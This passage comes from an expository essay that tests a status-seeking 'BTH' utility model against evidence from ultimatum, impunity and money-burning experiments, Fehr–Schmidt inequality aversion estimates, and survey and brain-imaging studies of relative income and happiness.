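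A BTH responder never refuses a positive offer here. Suppose λ = 1 and the offer is $2 out of $10. Accepting is worth 2 − 6 = −4. Refusing leaves the responder with nothing and the proposer $8 ahead, which is worth −8. In general, accepting an offer s gives the responder (1 + λ)s more utility than refusing, which is positive for any λ and any positive s.

In games between these two, the proposer keeps a fraction a of their share after a refusal. At λ = 1 the threshold is (1 − a)/(3 − a), which falls from one third in the ultimatum game to one fifth when the proposer keeps half, and to zero in the impunity game. If both players keep the same fraction, the threshold stays at one third however small the loss, because refusing shrinks the responder's gain and the proposer's lead in proportion. Ramzi Suleiman ran games of this second type in 1996, and Güth and Kocher report that even a weakened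 veto was enough to produce fair outcomes, as the BTH predicts.

Evidence from the impunity game is divided. Bolton and Zwick found that nearly all outcomes matched the purely selfish prediction once responders could no longer punish, compared with 30% in their ordinary ultimatum game. But in a 2009 study by Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues, between 30% and 40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60% to 70% in the ultimatum game. About as many refused in a private version, in which the proposer believed the responder had no choice to make and never learned of the decision. By refusing, these responders gave up money and fell further behind the proposer. Yamagishi and colleagues argued that anger commits people to turning down unfair treatment even when doing so achieves nothing in the case at hand. Consistent with this, Güth and Kocher's survey reports that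 responders who had to wait before deciding refused fewer unfair offers.

A defender of the theory can say that refusals fell by about half when they stopped hurting the proposer, as expected from the relative term, and that the remaining refusals protect the responder's self-respect. The 2017 simulation does include an agent's own opinion of its rank, which Snellman and colleagues call self-esteem. In the private version nobody else could see the refusal, so self-esteem is the only kind of status that could explain it. But a theory that includes self-esteem is very different from one that only adds up an agent's leads in money.

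### Refusing more than half

An offer above half gives the responder both money and a lead over the proposer, so s + λ(2s − 1) is positive whatever λ is. Some people still refuse such offers. Güth and Kocher describe a small but steady number of these refusals across experiments. In a video experiment in China, Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang (2004, *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers*) found that more than half of the responders were willing to reject some offers that favoured them.

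Researchers can easily miss refusals of high offers, because many ask responders for their lowest acceptable offer and assume that they would accept everything above it. A responder then cannot refuse 70% while accepting 50%. All the strategy-method studies in the meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues used a single cut-off like this, so some of the data behind the typical 30% threshold could not have contradicted the BTH on high offers.

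The best-known cases come from Joseph Henrich and colleagues' studies of 15 small-scale societies. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, proposers often offered more than half and responders often refused. Accepting a large gift there creates a debt and makes the receiver subordinate. By contrast, in Henrich's earlier study of the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, offers averaged 26%, below the BTH threshold, and only one of 21 responders refused.

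Among the findings that are awkward for the BTH, the refusals in Papua New Guinea fit its spirit best, because the responders were guarding their status. Adler or Veblen could have explained them easily. They fit the formula, however, only if accepting an offer creates a very large debt. A λ = 1 responder values an offer of 60% at 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of the whole sum, so the loss of standing from accepting it must outweigh that. The Machiguenga require the opposite adjustment, with λ close to zero. A defender can reasonably let λ and the sources of status differ between cultures, but then the one-third rule describes only some of them.

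### Wealth before the game

Starting wealth cancels out of the linear formula, so it should not affect the lowest offer a responder accepts. A direct test is to make players unequal before they bargain, as Olivier Armantier did in 2006 with large and very unequal endowments in repeated ultimatum games.

Other experiments suggest that what happened before the game does matter. *Perceived relative social status* found that a responder's standing relative to the proposer affected whether they accepted unfair offers. Larney and colleagues cite evidence that dictators give less to recipients who start with more money. Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the two roles in the ultimatum game, and participants paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Equal splits almost vanished, and offers settled near one third, so the split matched the ratio of the prices. A BTH agent would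 also offer about a third, but it would do so without the auction too, because the price has already been paid when the bargaining starts.

The model could be defended by assuming that players compare only what they win in the game. That would exclude differences in income between students, but not money that the experimenter hands out minutes earlier. A better repair is to drop the assumption that utility is linear in money. If an extra dollar is worth more to a poor responder than to a rich one, the poor responder will accept a lower offer, and the threshold will depend on starting wealth. This change would also explain why villagers in India accepted small shares of very large sums, but the lowest acceptable offer would no longer be one third of every sum.

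## Disliking being behind and liking being ahead

People who dislike unequal outcomes also turn down low offers, and the formula for their lowest acceptable share is the one that gives a BTH responder a third. Economists usually describe such people with a utility function that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed in 1999. For player i in a group of n it is

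Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where xᵢ is the player's own money, xⱼ is another player's, and "max( , 0)" means that a gap counts only when it is positive. The first sum adds up the amounts by which others are ahead of the player, and the second adds up the player's own leads. Dividing by n − 1 turns each sum into an average. The envy parameter α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and the guilt parameter β measures how much the player dislikes being ahead.

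Fehr and Schmidt assume that β lies between 0 and 1 and is no larger than α. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead of one other person is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to that person, because the gift shrinks the lead by $2. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought very implausible. They put no upper limit on α.

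### The BTH utility in these terms

With one neighbour, the BTH utility is the Fehr–Schmidt utility with α = λ and β = −λ. Each dollar the agent is behind lowers its utility by λ, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, but each dollar it is ahead raises its utility by λ instead of lowering it. With k neighbours and a plain sum over them, α = kλ and β = −kλ, because Fehr and Schmidt divide by the number of other people and the BTH utility does not. A BTH agent with ten neighbours and λ = 1 therefore has α = 10, while the most envious people in Fehr and Schmidt's calculations have α = 4.

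A Fehr–Schmidt responder accepts any share above α/(1 + 2α), which is the BTH threshold with α in place of λ. The threshold doesn't include the guilt parameter, because a responder offered less than half is behind. Refusals of low offers therefore can't show whether the responder would enjoy a lead.

The two utilities differ when the player is ahead. Suppose three people have α = 1, but the first has β = 0.6, the second has β = 0.25, and the third is a BTH agent with β = −1. All three value getting $2 while the other person gets $8 at −4, and an equal split of the $10 at 5. If they get the $8 instead, the first values the result at 4.4, the second at 6.5 and the third at 14. Only the first prefers the equal split to getting the $8.

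The three agents also differ in whom they would pay to harm. All three would pay up to 50 cents to destroy a richer person's dollar. The BTH agent would pay the same to destroy a poorer person's dollar, but the other two would pay nothing. The slope of the Fehr–Schmidt utility changes at the point of equality, so the other two agents' choices depend on who was already ahead. When β = −α, the slope is the same on both sides, so the BTH agent's choices don't depend on existing gaps.

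### Why Fehr and Schmidt left out people who enjoy a lead

Fehr and Schmidt wrote that people with a negative β, who enjoy being ahead, "clearly exist", but excluded them because they would behave almost the same as people with β = 0 in the games the model was meant to explain. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who knows the responder's threshold offers exactly that amount, whether they enjoy being ahead or only want the money. When several proposers compete for one responder, those who enjoy being ahead bid more eagerly, but competition pushes offers up to the whole sum anyway.

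Fehr and Schmidt found one exception, in a public goods game whose players can pay to punish each other. A free rider who loved being ahead might punish contributors. With four players, and punishment that costs 20 cents for each dollar it destroys, they calculated that β would have to be below −0.75, which they considered implausible. The correct figure is −1.5, because the money spent also shrinks the free rider's lead over the other two contributors. But a BTH agent that sums its leads over three neighbours has β = −3 at λ = 1, so it would pay to punish contributors.

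Fehr and Schmidt assumed four types of people to see whether one population could account for behaviour in several games. In the table, a proposer does not know the responder's type.

| Share of people | α | Lowest share accepted | β | Best offer as proposer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | anything | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

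A BTH responder with λ = 1 has the same threshold as the third type, so on these numbers the one-third rule describes 30% of people.

The table also shows why proposers' offers are such weak evidence of whether they like being ahead. A purely selfish proposer does best by offering a third of the sum, which 90% of these responders accept, leaving it with 60% on average. Offering a quarter lowers that average to 45%, because only 60% accept. A BTH proposer also does best by offering a third. At λ = 1 its expected utility is 0.9 of the sum for that offer, 0.75 for a quarter and 0.67 for four ninths.

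### Two other ways to write the comparison

In 2000 Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival model, ERC (equity, reciprocity and competition), in which people compare their share of the total with an equal share. *Social Utility, Inequality Aversion, and Rank-Status*, by Cavve, Hurlstone and Farrell, gives a two-player formula in which utility is the player's own money times a weight, minus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between the player's share and one half, so it is small near an equal split and rises faster further away. In bigger groups, ERC players compare themselves only with the average. If a player has $5 and the others have $0 and $10, the ERC penalty is zero, while a Fehr–Schmidt player minds both gaps. The relative term of the BTH is also zero, since a lead of 5 and a deficit of 5 cancel out. But if this player gets another dollar, the BTH agent's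 relative term rises, and the ERC player starts to mind having more than an equal share.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin (2002) wrote utility as a weighted sum of both players' money, and let the weight on the other person's money depend on who is ahead. For people with competitive preferences, the weight is never positive. For inequality-averse people, it is negative when the other person is richer and positive when the other person is poorer. For people who care about social welfare, it is always positive, and larger when the other person is poorer. The BTH agent puts the same negative weight on its neighbour's money whoever is ahead, so its preference is competitive. In Charness and Rabin's experiments, people cared more about raising everybody's payoffs, especially those of the worst off, than about reducing differences. That is evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's model, and stronger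 evidence against the BTH.

### Envy and the wish to be ahead

Envy is pain at somebody else's advantage, so it ends when the gap closes. A person with α = 1 and β = 0 is envious but has no interest in being ahead. Wanting to be ahead is a separate motive that continues past equality. The BTH agent has both motives in equal strength, because it values cutting its deficit by a dollar as much as extending its lead by a dollar.

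Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of envy. Niels van de Ven, Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters (2009) found that benign envy makes people want to raise their own position, while malicious envy makes them want to damage the position of the person above them. Dutch has a separate word for each, so they began by asking Dutch participants to recall both experiences. They found the same two patterns among Americans and Spaniards, whose languages have one word for both.

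The envy parameter α doesn't distinguish benign from malicious envy. If earning a dollar and destroying a neighbour's dollar cost the same, a BTH agent earns the dollar, which looks like benign envy. If destroying the neighbour's money is cheap enough, the agent does that instead. A person whose envy is purely benign would never do this, so no positive α can represent them, because every positive α implies some price at which harming a richer neighbour is worthwhile.

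### How people rate a lead

Fehr and Schmidt based the shape of their utility partly on *Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, 1989). Participants imagined a dispute with another person and rated their satisfaction, from −5 to 5, with a series of possible settlements that gave a dollar amount for each side. Satisfaction typically rose steeply as a participant's deficit shrank and fell slightly as their lead grew. A BTH agent's satisfaction would keep rising at the same rate after it pulled ahead.

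The study also varied whether the dispute was personal or about business, and whether the relationship with the other person was positive, neutral or negative. Both made a large difference to how people felt about being ahead, but not to how they felt about being behind. According to Cavve and colleagues, individuals also varied much more in their attitude to being ahead, while almost everyone disliked being behind. The BTH's claim that people dislike being behind is therefore fairly secure, at least for ratings, but whether they like being ahead depends on the person and the situation.

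In 2015 Benjamin Beranek, Robin Cubitt and Simon Gächter repeated part of the study with a larger and more diverse sample. On average, their participants disliked being ahead more clearly than the original ones had, but about a third preferred to be ahead, the largest share of competitive people in any of these studies. The settlements were hypothetical, however, so participants gave up no money by expressing a wish to win or to be fair.

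Cavve and colleagues compared inequality aversion with concern for rank. They asked people to rate allocations between themselves and one or two others, and worked out which model fitted each person best. Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion model fitted the largest group, ahead of models based on rank or the group average. This was true even for vacation time, which researchers had assumed people judge without looking at what others get.

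### Paying to destroy other people's money

A more demanding test is whether people will spend their own money to make others poorer. Zizzo and Oswald (2001) studied this experimentally in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* According to the magazine Reason (2002), groups of four began with nearly equal amounts and played a gambling game on computers. During the game, two of the four received extra cash, and everyone knew about it. Afterwards, each player could pay to "burn" some of the others' winnings anonymously. According to innovations-report's article on the study, *New Research Shows Just How Much We Hate Winners*, 62% of people did so.

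Purely selfish players would never burn anything, so this is good evidence that many people put a negative weight on other people's money. Whether it supports the BTH depends on whose money they burned. A BTH agent doesn't care which neighbour loses the money. At λ = 1 and with three neighbours, it burns as much as it can if destroying a dollar costs less than 25 cents, and nothing if it costs more.

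Zizzo and Oswald found instead that people burned much more of the money of richer players. Many of them, especially those who had not received the extra cash, also cared whether the other person deserved the money. When burning became more expensive, people usually cut back by a smaller percentage than the price had risen, so they spent more on it in total. Envy would lead people to target the rich, but none of these models covers a concern with who deserves their money, because they include only the amounts.

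In a later experiment, reported in *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo had everyone make a burning decision but carried out only that of one randomly chosen person, so nobody had to burn to make up for what others might burn. Almost half still burned, and they destroyed about 23% of the other participants' earnings. Three in four participants seemed to want more equal ranks, which supports theories in which people care how money is divided among others. A BTH agent doesn't care about this division, because only its neighbours' total enters its utility. The poorer participants burned at least as much as the richer ones.

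### Choosing a lead when it costs nothing

*A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2011) reports the cleanest test of the sign of β. At Royal Holloway, University of London, 72 people played four games without learning any results in between. The researchers excluded 11 whose answers did not give a single value for each parameter, leaving 61. They calculated α from the lowest offer each person would accept out of £20 in an ultimatum game.

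To measure β, they gave each person 21 choices between £20 for themselves with nothing for somebody else, and an equal amount for both. The equal amount rose from nothing to £20 each, and the point at which a person switched to it gives β. Somebody indifferent between the £20 and £12 each, for instance, would give up £8 to remove a gap of £20, so their β is 8/20, or 0.4. On average, people switched at about £11 each.

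A BTH agent never switches. At λ = 1, it values having £20 while the other person has nothing at 40, and £20 each at 20. In the last row, giving the other person £20 is free, but six of the 61 participants (10%) still chose to leave them with nothing. This may overstate the number of competitive people, because a purely selfish person is indifferent in that row and might choose either option. Blanco and colleagues recorded β as zero for these six because the list could not measure how far below zero it was.

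The four games also test how well such parameters predict an individual's choices. The model predicts that anyone with β above 0.5 will offer half in the ultimatum game. Of the 33 people in this group, 18 did, compared with 11 of the 26 with a lower β. That difference could easily be due to chance. The model did better at predicting how many people overall would offer half. A value of λ estimated from a person's refusals may not predict much about their other choices either.

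### The dispute over the fitted numbers

Shortly before the BTH papers, economists argued bitterly about where Fehr and Schmidt's numbers came from. *On the Explanatory Value of Inequity Aversion Theory* (Shaked, 2006) argues that an offer of half shows only that a proposer's β is at least 0.5, so ultimatum games cannot determine β for the 40% of proposers who make that offer. Fehr and Schmidt gave them all 0.6. Shaked pointed out that their account of contributions in the game with punishment needed a β of at least 0.6, and their account of a market game needed one below 0.83. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that the people with the highest α had the highest β, which the ultimatum data could not show. Shaked concluded that numbers chosen with the results in view may be compatible with those results but cannot explain them. In *Experimental economics*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) used the research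 on inequality aversion as a case study in how their field could be more careful.

Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to estimate the distribution. They had chosen one consistent with the ultimatum data, and had called their comparison with other games a crude first test. In later papers on contracts they used only two types, 60% purely selfish and 40% with α = 2 and β = 0.6, and Binmore and Shaked accused them of changing the numbers to suit new data. Fehr and Schmidt answered that solving those games with four types would have been very tedious, and that they had used the same two types in all three papers. They also objected that social norms, the explanation Binmore and Shaked preferred, could accommodate any result, because nothing determines in advance which norm applies.

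Eckel and Gintis (2009) joined the debate in *Blaming the Messenger*, calling the critique "deeply flawed". Binmore and Shaked wrote in a rejoinder that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims.

In the experiment that Blanco and colleagues ran at Royal Holloway in 2005, the distribution of α was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but 56% of people had a β of at least 0.5, compared with the assumed 40%. The assumed link between the two parameters was absent. Their correlation was −0.03, and 23 of the 61 people disliked being ahead more than being behind. Shaked was right about this link, the weakest part of the calibration. The BTH assumes an even stronger link, because it sets β equal to −α for everybody.

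### The pooled estimates

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combines 289 estimates of Fehr and Schmidt's parameters from 40 articles. The weighted average is 0.467 for α, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642, and 0.331 for β, with an interval from 0.266 to 0.396. An α of 0.467 implies that a responder's lowest acceptable share is about 24%, somewhat below the BTH's third. The average β is positive, whereas the BTH requires a negative β. As values of λ, the two averages are 0.47 for people who are behind and −0.33 for people who are ahead.

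Estimates of α and β depend heavily on the type of task. In games where both players make decisions, the unweighted averages are 0.63 for α and 0.11 for β. When one person chooses between divisions, the averages are 0.12 and 0.31, and the median α is slightly below zero. People seem to mind being behind mainly when somebody else has put them there, as Blount found with offers made by chance. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that α in games partly measures the wish to repay unkindness.

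Averages can hide a competitive minority. Of the 144 estimates of β, 20 are below zero, 12 of them statistically distinguishable from it. Many of the estimates are averages for whole groups, so they don't show that 14% of people are competitive. Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk (2019) had students in Zurich choose between pairs of divisions of money, and fitted a model that sorts people into a few groups by their choices. In one set of estimates that Nunnari and Pozzi report, 40.5% of people had an α of −0.159 and 47.4% had one of −0.065, so they put a small positive value on the money of somebody richer than themselves. The remaining 12.1%, with an α of 0.437, were the only group that disliked being behind, as a BTH agent does, so at most about 12% of that sample were BTH agents.

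The share of people who look competitive therefore ranges from about one in ten, in choices with real money, to one in three, in ratings of imaginary settlements. The 62% who burned money in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment don't belong in this range, because envy alone can make someone burn a richer person's money. In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind. This is evidence against the self-interest hypothesis, but it gives the BTH little support, because most people who care how much money others have would rather not be far ahead of them.

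## Evidence that people compare themselves, and with whom

The players in these experiments were mostly strangers, and the experimenter told them how much everybody had. Outside the laboratory, people find their own comparisons. The BTH utility assumes that people care about their standing, that they compare themselves with their neighbours (the people they have ties to), and that they judge their standing by accumulated wealth. Surveys, brain scans and natural experiments give good evidence for the first assumption. The evidence for the second is mixed, and few studies have tested the third.

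### More money or a better position

In the 1990s Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff, faculty members and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, the respondent would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the second, the respondent would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. Harvard Magazine reported that 48% chose the first. According to Truyts, the share choosing the better position relative to others was up to 80% for some goods. It was highest for attractiveness and intelligence, and almost 20% for vacation time.

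An agent with relative weight λ who compares itself with one typical person values the first world at 50 + 25λ and the second at 100 − 100λ, in thousands of dollars, so it chooses the first if λ is above 0.4. A BTH agent with λ = 1 values the two worlds at 75 and 0, so the hypothesis is inconsistent with the choices of the roughly half of respondents who chose the second world. The other half did not necessarily enjoy being ahead, since someone with an envy parameter above 0.5 and no interest in a lead would also choose the first world, to avoid being $100,000 behind.

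Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin used a smaller gap in 1991, asking respondents to choose between a magazine that would pay them $35,000 and their colleagues $38,000, and one that would pay them $33,000 and their colleagues $30,000. By the same arithmetic, anyone with λ above a third should take the lower salary, yet Truyts reports that 85% took the higher one. So nearly half of the people in the other survey had λ above 0.4, but at most 15% in this one had λ above a third. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that such answers depend on how a survey is built and on what respondents know, and these two results support that. Nationality also seems to matter. Shigeoka and Yamada (2016), in *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK*, found that British respondents compared incomes more than American ones.

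Tversky and Griffin also asked a second group where they would be happier, and 64% named the magazine with the lower salary. People apparently expect comparisons to make them less happy but choose the higher salary anyway. The BTH is about what people pursue, so the choices of the 85% who took the higher salary are more relevant to it than evidence about happiness.

### Respect

The desire for respect looks stronger than the desire for a higher relative income. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, sociology, economics and public health. By their definition, a fundamental motive must affect lasting well-being and health, guide behaviour in many settings, not be a by-product of another motive, and appear in people of different cultures, ages and personalities. They concluded that the desire for status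 meets all four criteria.

In one set of studies in the review, people's standing among friends, colleagues or neighbours predicted their well-being with an average standardised coefficient of 0.45, which is large for this kind of research. A survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries found that those who felt respected were happier in every region, even after the researchers allowed for how well people's need to belong was met. Most, but not all, of this evidence is correlational. When business students moved from their classmates to new colleagues, their well-being rose or fell with their status. In an experiment, participants made to feel higher in status reported more well-being than those made to feel lower.

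The review supports the BTH only in part. Snellman and colleagues saw the wish for status as the dominant force in social life, whereas Anderson and colleagues treat it as one basic motive among others, such as the need to belong. Anderson and colleagues also define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference, and separate it from money. People give it to somebody who seems competent and willing to use that competence to help them, so an agent that kept every dollar would soon lose it. This view of status is close to the 2017 argument that social ties bring status, but far from the later formula, which counts only wealth.

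A person can want respect without wanting more of it than others get. In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested whether people want higher status than others, using 226 students in groups of five. Each student received a made-up report of how the group had rated their status (4 or 6 out of 7) and the others' average status (also 4 or 6). Students rated at 6 felt better when the others had 4 than when everybody had 6, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Students felt no better when everybody had 6 than when everybody had 4.

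Anderson and Hildreth concluded that people care only about relative status, but the data fit the BTH nearly as well. Under the BTH, an agent with four neighbours and λ = 1 gains 10 from a two-point rise for itself alone and 2 from a two-point rise for the whole group. An experiment of this size could easily miss the second effect, which is a fifth as large as the first. In a second study, 715 people recruited online preferred to have higher status than others even if that meant lower status for everybody. Both results suggest that people enjoy being more respected than others, although most of the experiments with money found that people would rather not be far ahead.

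### In the scanner

In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), Klaus Fliessbach and colleagues in Bonn put pairs of people in adjacent scanners and paid them for correct answers in a simple estimation task. HealthDay's *Social Comparison Important in Brain's Reward Processing* reports that the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, was more active when somebody received more than their partner.

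Many later studies have found the same. *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains* (Yaple and Yu, 2020) pooled 39 imaging studies of money (1,231 participants) and 23 of status (572 participants). In both, comparison with somebody worse off activated the striatum, and comparison with somebody better off produced activity like that seen with losses. *The envious brain* (2010) reports that people who had lost money could show about as much striatal activity as after a real gain if they learned that another person had lost more. Under the BTH formula with λ = 1, an agent that loses $5 while its only neighbour loses $15 is also better off, by 5.

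These results are weaker evidence for the BTH than they look. Of the 39 studies of money, 22 used the ultimatum game, where a person who is behind has usually also received a poor offer, so the scans don't separate the effect of being behind from the effect of getting little. Striatal activity also doesn't show how much money anyone would give up to be ahead. A player in the dictator game may enjoy being ahead and still give money away. In an experiment by Ifcher and co-authors that measured self-reported well-being, participants disliked being poorer than others, but there was no evidence that they liked being richer.

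### Colleagues, neighbours and the next house

Researchers who use surveys usually have to guess whom people compare themselves with. In *Satisfaction and Comparison Income*, Clark and Oswald (1995) used data on 5,195 British employees who had rated their satisfaction with their jobs from 1 to 7 in 1991. For each employee, they estimated the typical earnings of people with the same education, age, region and occupation. In their model of satisfaction, this comparison income had a coefficient of −0.2, and the employee's own income had one of 0.11. The data were consistent with equal and opposite effects, which would mean that a pay rise for all similar workers makes none of them more satisfied. However, the comparison group is a statistical construction, and an employee may know none of its members. Workers who earn less than is typical may be disappointed in their own careers rather than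 envious of others.

*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) defined the comparison group by where people live. It combined two waves of an American survey, from 1987–88 and 1992–94, with estimates of average earnings in areas of about 150,000 people. The World Database of Happiness entry for the published version, *Study Luttmer (2005)*, lists a sample of 8,944. In the simplest model, happiness on a seven-point scale rose by 0.20 for each unit of the logarithm of a household's own income and fell by 0.20 for each unit of the logarithm of average local income. Doubling the income of everyone else in the area would therefore lower a person's happiness by about 0.14 points, a small change on this scale and the same as the effect of halving their own income.

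At λ = 1, a BTH agent that averages its comparisons should give its neighbours' income half the weight of its own. The ratio is 10/11 for an agent that sums over ten neighbours and almost 1 for one that sums over a large group. Luttmer's equal coefficients therefore favour the summing rule, if people compare themselves with a large group. But errors in reported income would also shrink the coefficient on own income and make the relative term look larger than it is.

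An area of 150,000 people is not a neighbourhood in the BTH sense, but Luttmer found signs that closer ties matter. The effect was stronger for people who socialised more with their neighbours, but not for those who socialised more with friends elsewhere. People were less happy when neighbours with the same level of education earned more, and hardly reacted to the earnings of other neighbours. This fits Festinger's idea that people compare themselves with others like them. A BTH agent, by contrast, gives every neighbour the same weight. Renters and owners reacted alike, which is evidence against the explanation that rich neighbours make people less happy only by making housing more expensive.

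When the European Social Survey asked people in 18 countries whom they compared their incomes with, the most common answer was colleagues. People also compare themselves with relatives. Truyts describes a study by David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite of American women whose sisters-in-law had no job. These women were more likely to work if their own husband earned less than the sister-in-law's husband. This result is based on behaviour, so it doesn't depend on self-reports.

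Experiments with random assignment provide stronger evidence. David Card and colleagues (2012) told a randomly chosen group of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries, and then surveyed everyone. Among employees paid less than the median for their unit and occupation, those told about the site were less satisfied and more likely to be looking for a new job. Employees above the median were unaffected. If λ were the same in both directions, they should have gained as much satisfaction as the lower-paid employees lost.

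Peter Kuhn and colleagues (2011) studied the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which draws a postcode at random each week and gives cash and a new BMW to ticket holders who live there. Households without a ticket spent more on cars if they lived next door to winners, but the researchers found no sign that they were less happy. By contrast, a BTH agent's utility would fall by λ for each dollar its neighbour won, but it would want a new car no more than before, because with linear utility the neighbour's money does not change the value of the agent's own next dollar.

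In 2001 Norway's tax records became easy to search online, so people could compare their income with that of a neighbour, a colleague, an old classmate or anyone else in the country. Ricardo Perez-Truglia (2020) compared surveys from 1985 to 2013 and estimated that the change widened the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians by 29% and the life satisfaction gap by 21%. Online access did not change anyone's income, but Norwegians either learned where they stood or learned that others now knew it.

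### What people can see

Few of these studies measured accumulated wealth. Clark and Oswald measured pay, and Luttmer used earnings as a stand-in for consumption, which he thought people actually compare. Perez-Truglia sorted people by income, although Norway's records also listed wealth. Someone with a high salary and large debts would look rich in all of these studies but poor in a BTH simulation.

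*"Endogenous" Relative Concerns* (Ramalingam, 2009) defines status inside a firm as the difference between two workers' output, on the grounds that wages are often secret whereas job titles, which reflect output, are public. Participants in Ifcher's experiment disliked having fewer points than others just as much when the points were worth no money, which suggests that they were not comparing themselves only on money.

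Status may depend on how rich other people think someone is, rather than on that person's actual standing. *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025) separated the two using choices by 4,934 Americans, some about income and others about school grades or car safety. In the income experiments, each option gave the respondent's income, the average income in the country, and what others believed the respondent earned. To reduce the temptation to sound modest, the main version asked people to predict which option most others would choose, and paid them for being right.

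On average, people would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the country's average income by 1%, and 0.259% to make others believe they earned 1% more. For someone who earns the average income and compares themselves with it, the first figure implies a λ of about 0.2, a fifth of the BTH value. Bottan and colleagues then calculated how much people cared about actually being richer if others' beliefs stayed the same. Their best estimate was slightly below zero, and the upper end of the 90% confidence interval was 19.3% of the value of being seen as richer.

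The BTH's relative term is a sum of actual leads, so this evidence fits it poorly. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people's predictions of what others would choose reveal their own wishes only if they assume that others resemble them. When asked directly about their own preferences, the average respondent wanted to look poorer. Bottan and colleagues attribute this to a taboo on vanity, but it also shows how much the result depends on the wording.

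### Rank or gap

The BTH measures the gap in dollars, but much of the survey evidence favours rank. Christopher Boyce, Gordon Brown and Simon Moore (2010), whose study Anderson and colleagues include in their review, used data on some 12,000 British adults to work out the average income of each person's comparison group and the person's rank within it. Rank predicted life satisfaction, and once they accounted for it, neither the person's own income nor the group's average improved the prediction. People also gave more weight to those above them than to those below. Card and colleagues likewise found that differences in rank mattered more than differences in pay.

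Rank alone probably doesn't explain how people compare themselves, since a mix of rank and distance did best in the direct test that Hopkins cites. The extra weight people put on those above them also resembles the envy parameter more than the BTH's equal treatment of leads and deficits.

### When everybody gets richer

Richard Easterlin set off the longest-running dispute about relative income in 1974. Truyts recounts his evidence. Within a country, richer people say they are happier. But average happiness did not rise in the United States up to 1980, although median family income grew by 40%, or in Japan between 1958 and 1987, although real income per person grew fivefold. Easterlin concluded that raising everybody's income would not raise everybody's happiness.

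That conclusion is stronger than what the BTH predicts. A BTH agent gains 1 from a dollar that everybody gets and 1 + λk from a dollar that only it gets, so growth should make people happier at 1/(1 + λk) of the rate estimated by comparing rich and poor neighbours. With λ = 1, the fraction is a half for one neighbour and one eleventh for ten. Easterlin's flat happiness trends imply a fraction of zero, which no finite λ can produce.

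Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) argued that the fraction is close to 1. Using data on many more countries, they found that people in richer countries were more satisfied, by about as much as the difference between rich and poor people within a country would predict. Average happiness also tended to rise as countries grew. They attributed Japan's flat trend partly to changes in the survey questions, though the United States remained an exception. On their figures, λk is near zero and relative income matters little. Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010 that happiness and income rise and fall together over a few years, as economies boom and slump, but are unrelated over ten years or more. The dispute leaves λ anywhere between negligible and overwhelming, so it can't support the value of 1.

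Richer neighbours can even make people more satisfied. Using Danish records on about 9,000 small neighbourhoods, Andrew Clark, Nicolai Kristensen and Niels Westergård-Nielsen (2009) found that, among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were more satisfied with their finances. In Russia, Claudia Senik (2004) found that people were more satisfied when others like them earned more, and suggested that people took those earnings as a sign of their own prospects. In the 2025 American choices, 41.4% of people preferred a higher average income for others.

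Defenders of relative income reply that rich neighbours also bring good schools and safe streets, which can hide the pain of comparison. The Danish study supports them. Among people with the same income and the same neighbourhood median income, those ranked ten percentage points higher locally scored 0.11 points higher on a six-point scale. But the BTH utility has no term for good schools, so a BTH agent with a fixed income would always prefer its neighbours to be poorer.

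All of these numbers depend on what people mean by their answers. Someone in a rich area may answer "fairly happy" by local standards but feel as well as someone elsewhere who answers "very happy". Luttmer checked this with other measures of well-being that he thought were less likely to shift with local standards, and he found the same pattern. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a more general problem in 2019. A scale records only the order of people's feelings, so spacing the answers in a different but equally legitimate way can reverse which of two groups is happier on average.

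Data on health and lifespan avoid this problem. Truyts cites Michael Marmot's studies of British civil servants, who were all well educated and reasonably paid. Death rates were higher in the lower grades, even after allowing for other causes. But civil servants in higher grades also have more control over their work, which is hard to separate from status in these studies.

Luttmer explains why economists accept these weaknesses. Somebody who envies the neighbours behaves just like somebody who doesn't, unless one person's choices can change another's income or comparisons affect how much people want particular goods. Ultimatum and burning games reveal λ because players can change what others have.

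### Status for itself or for what it buys

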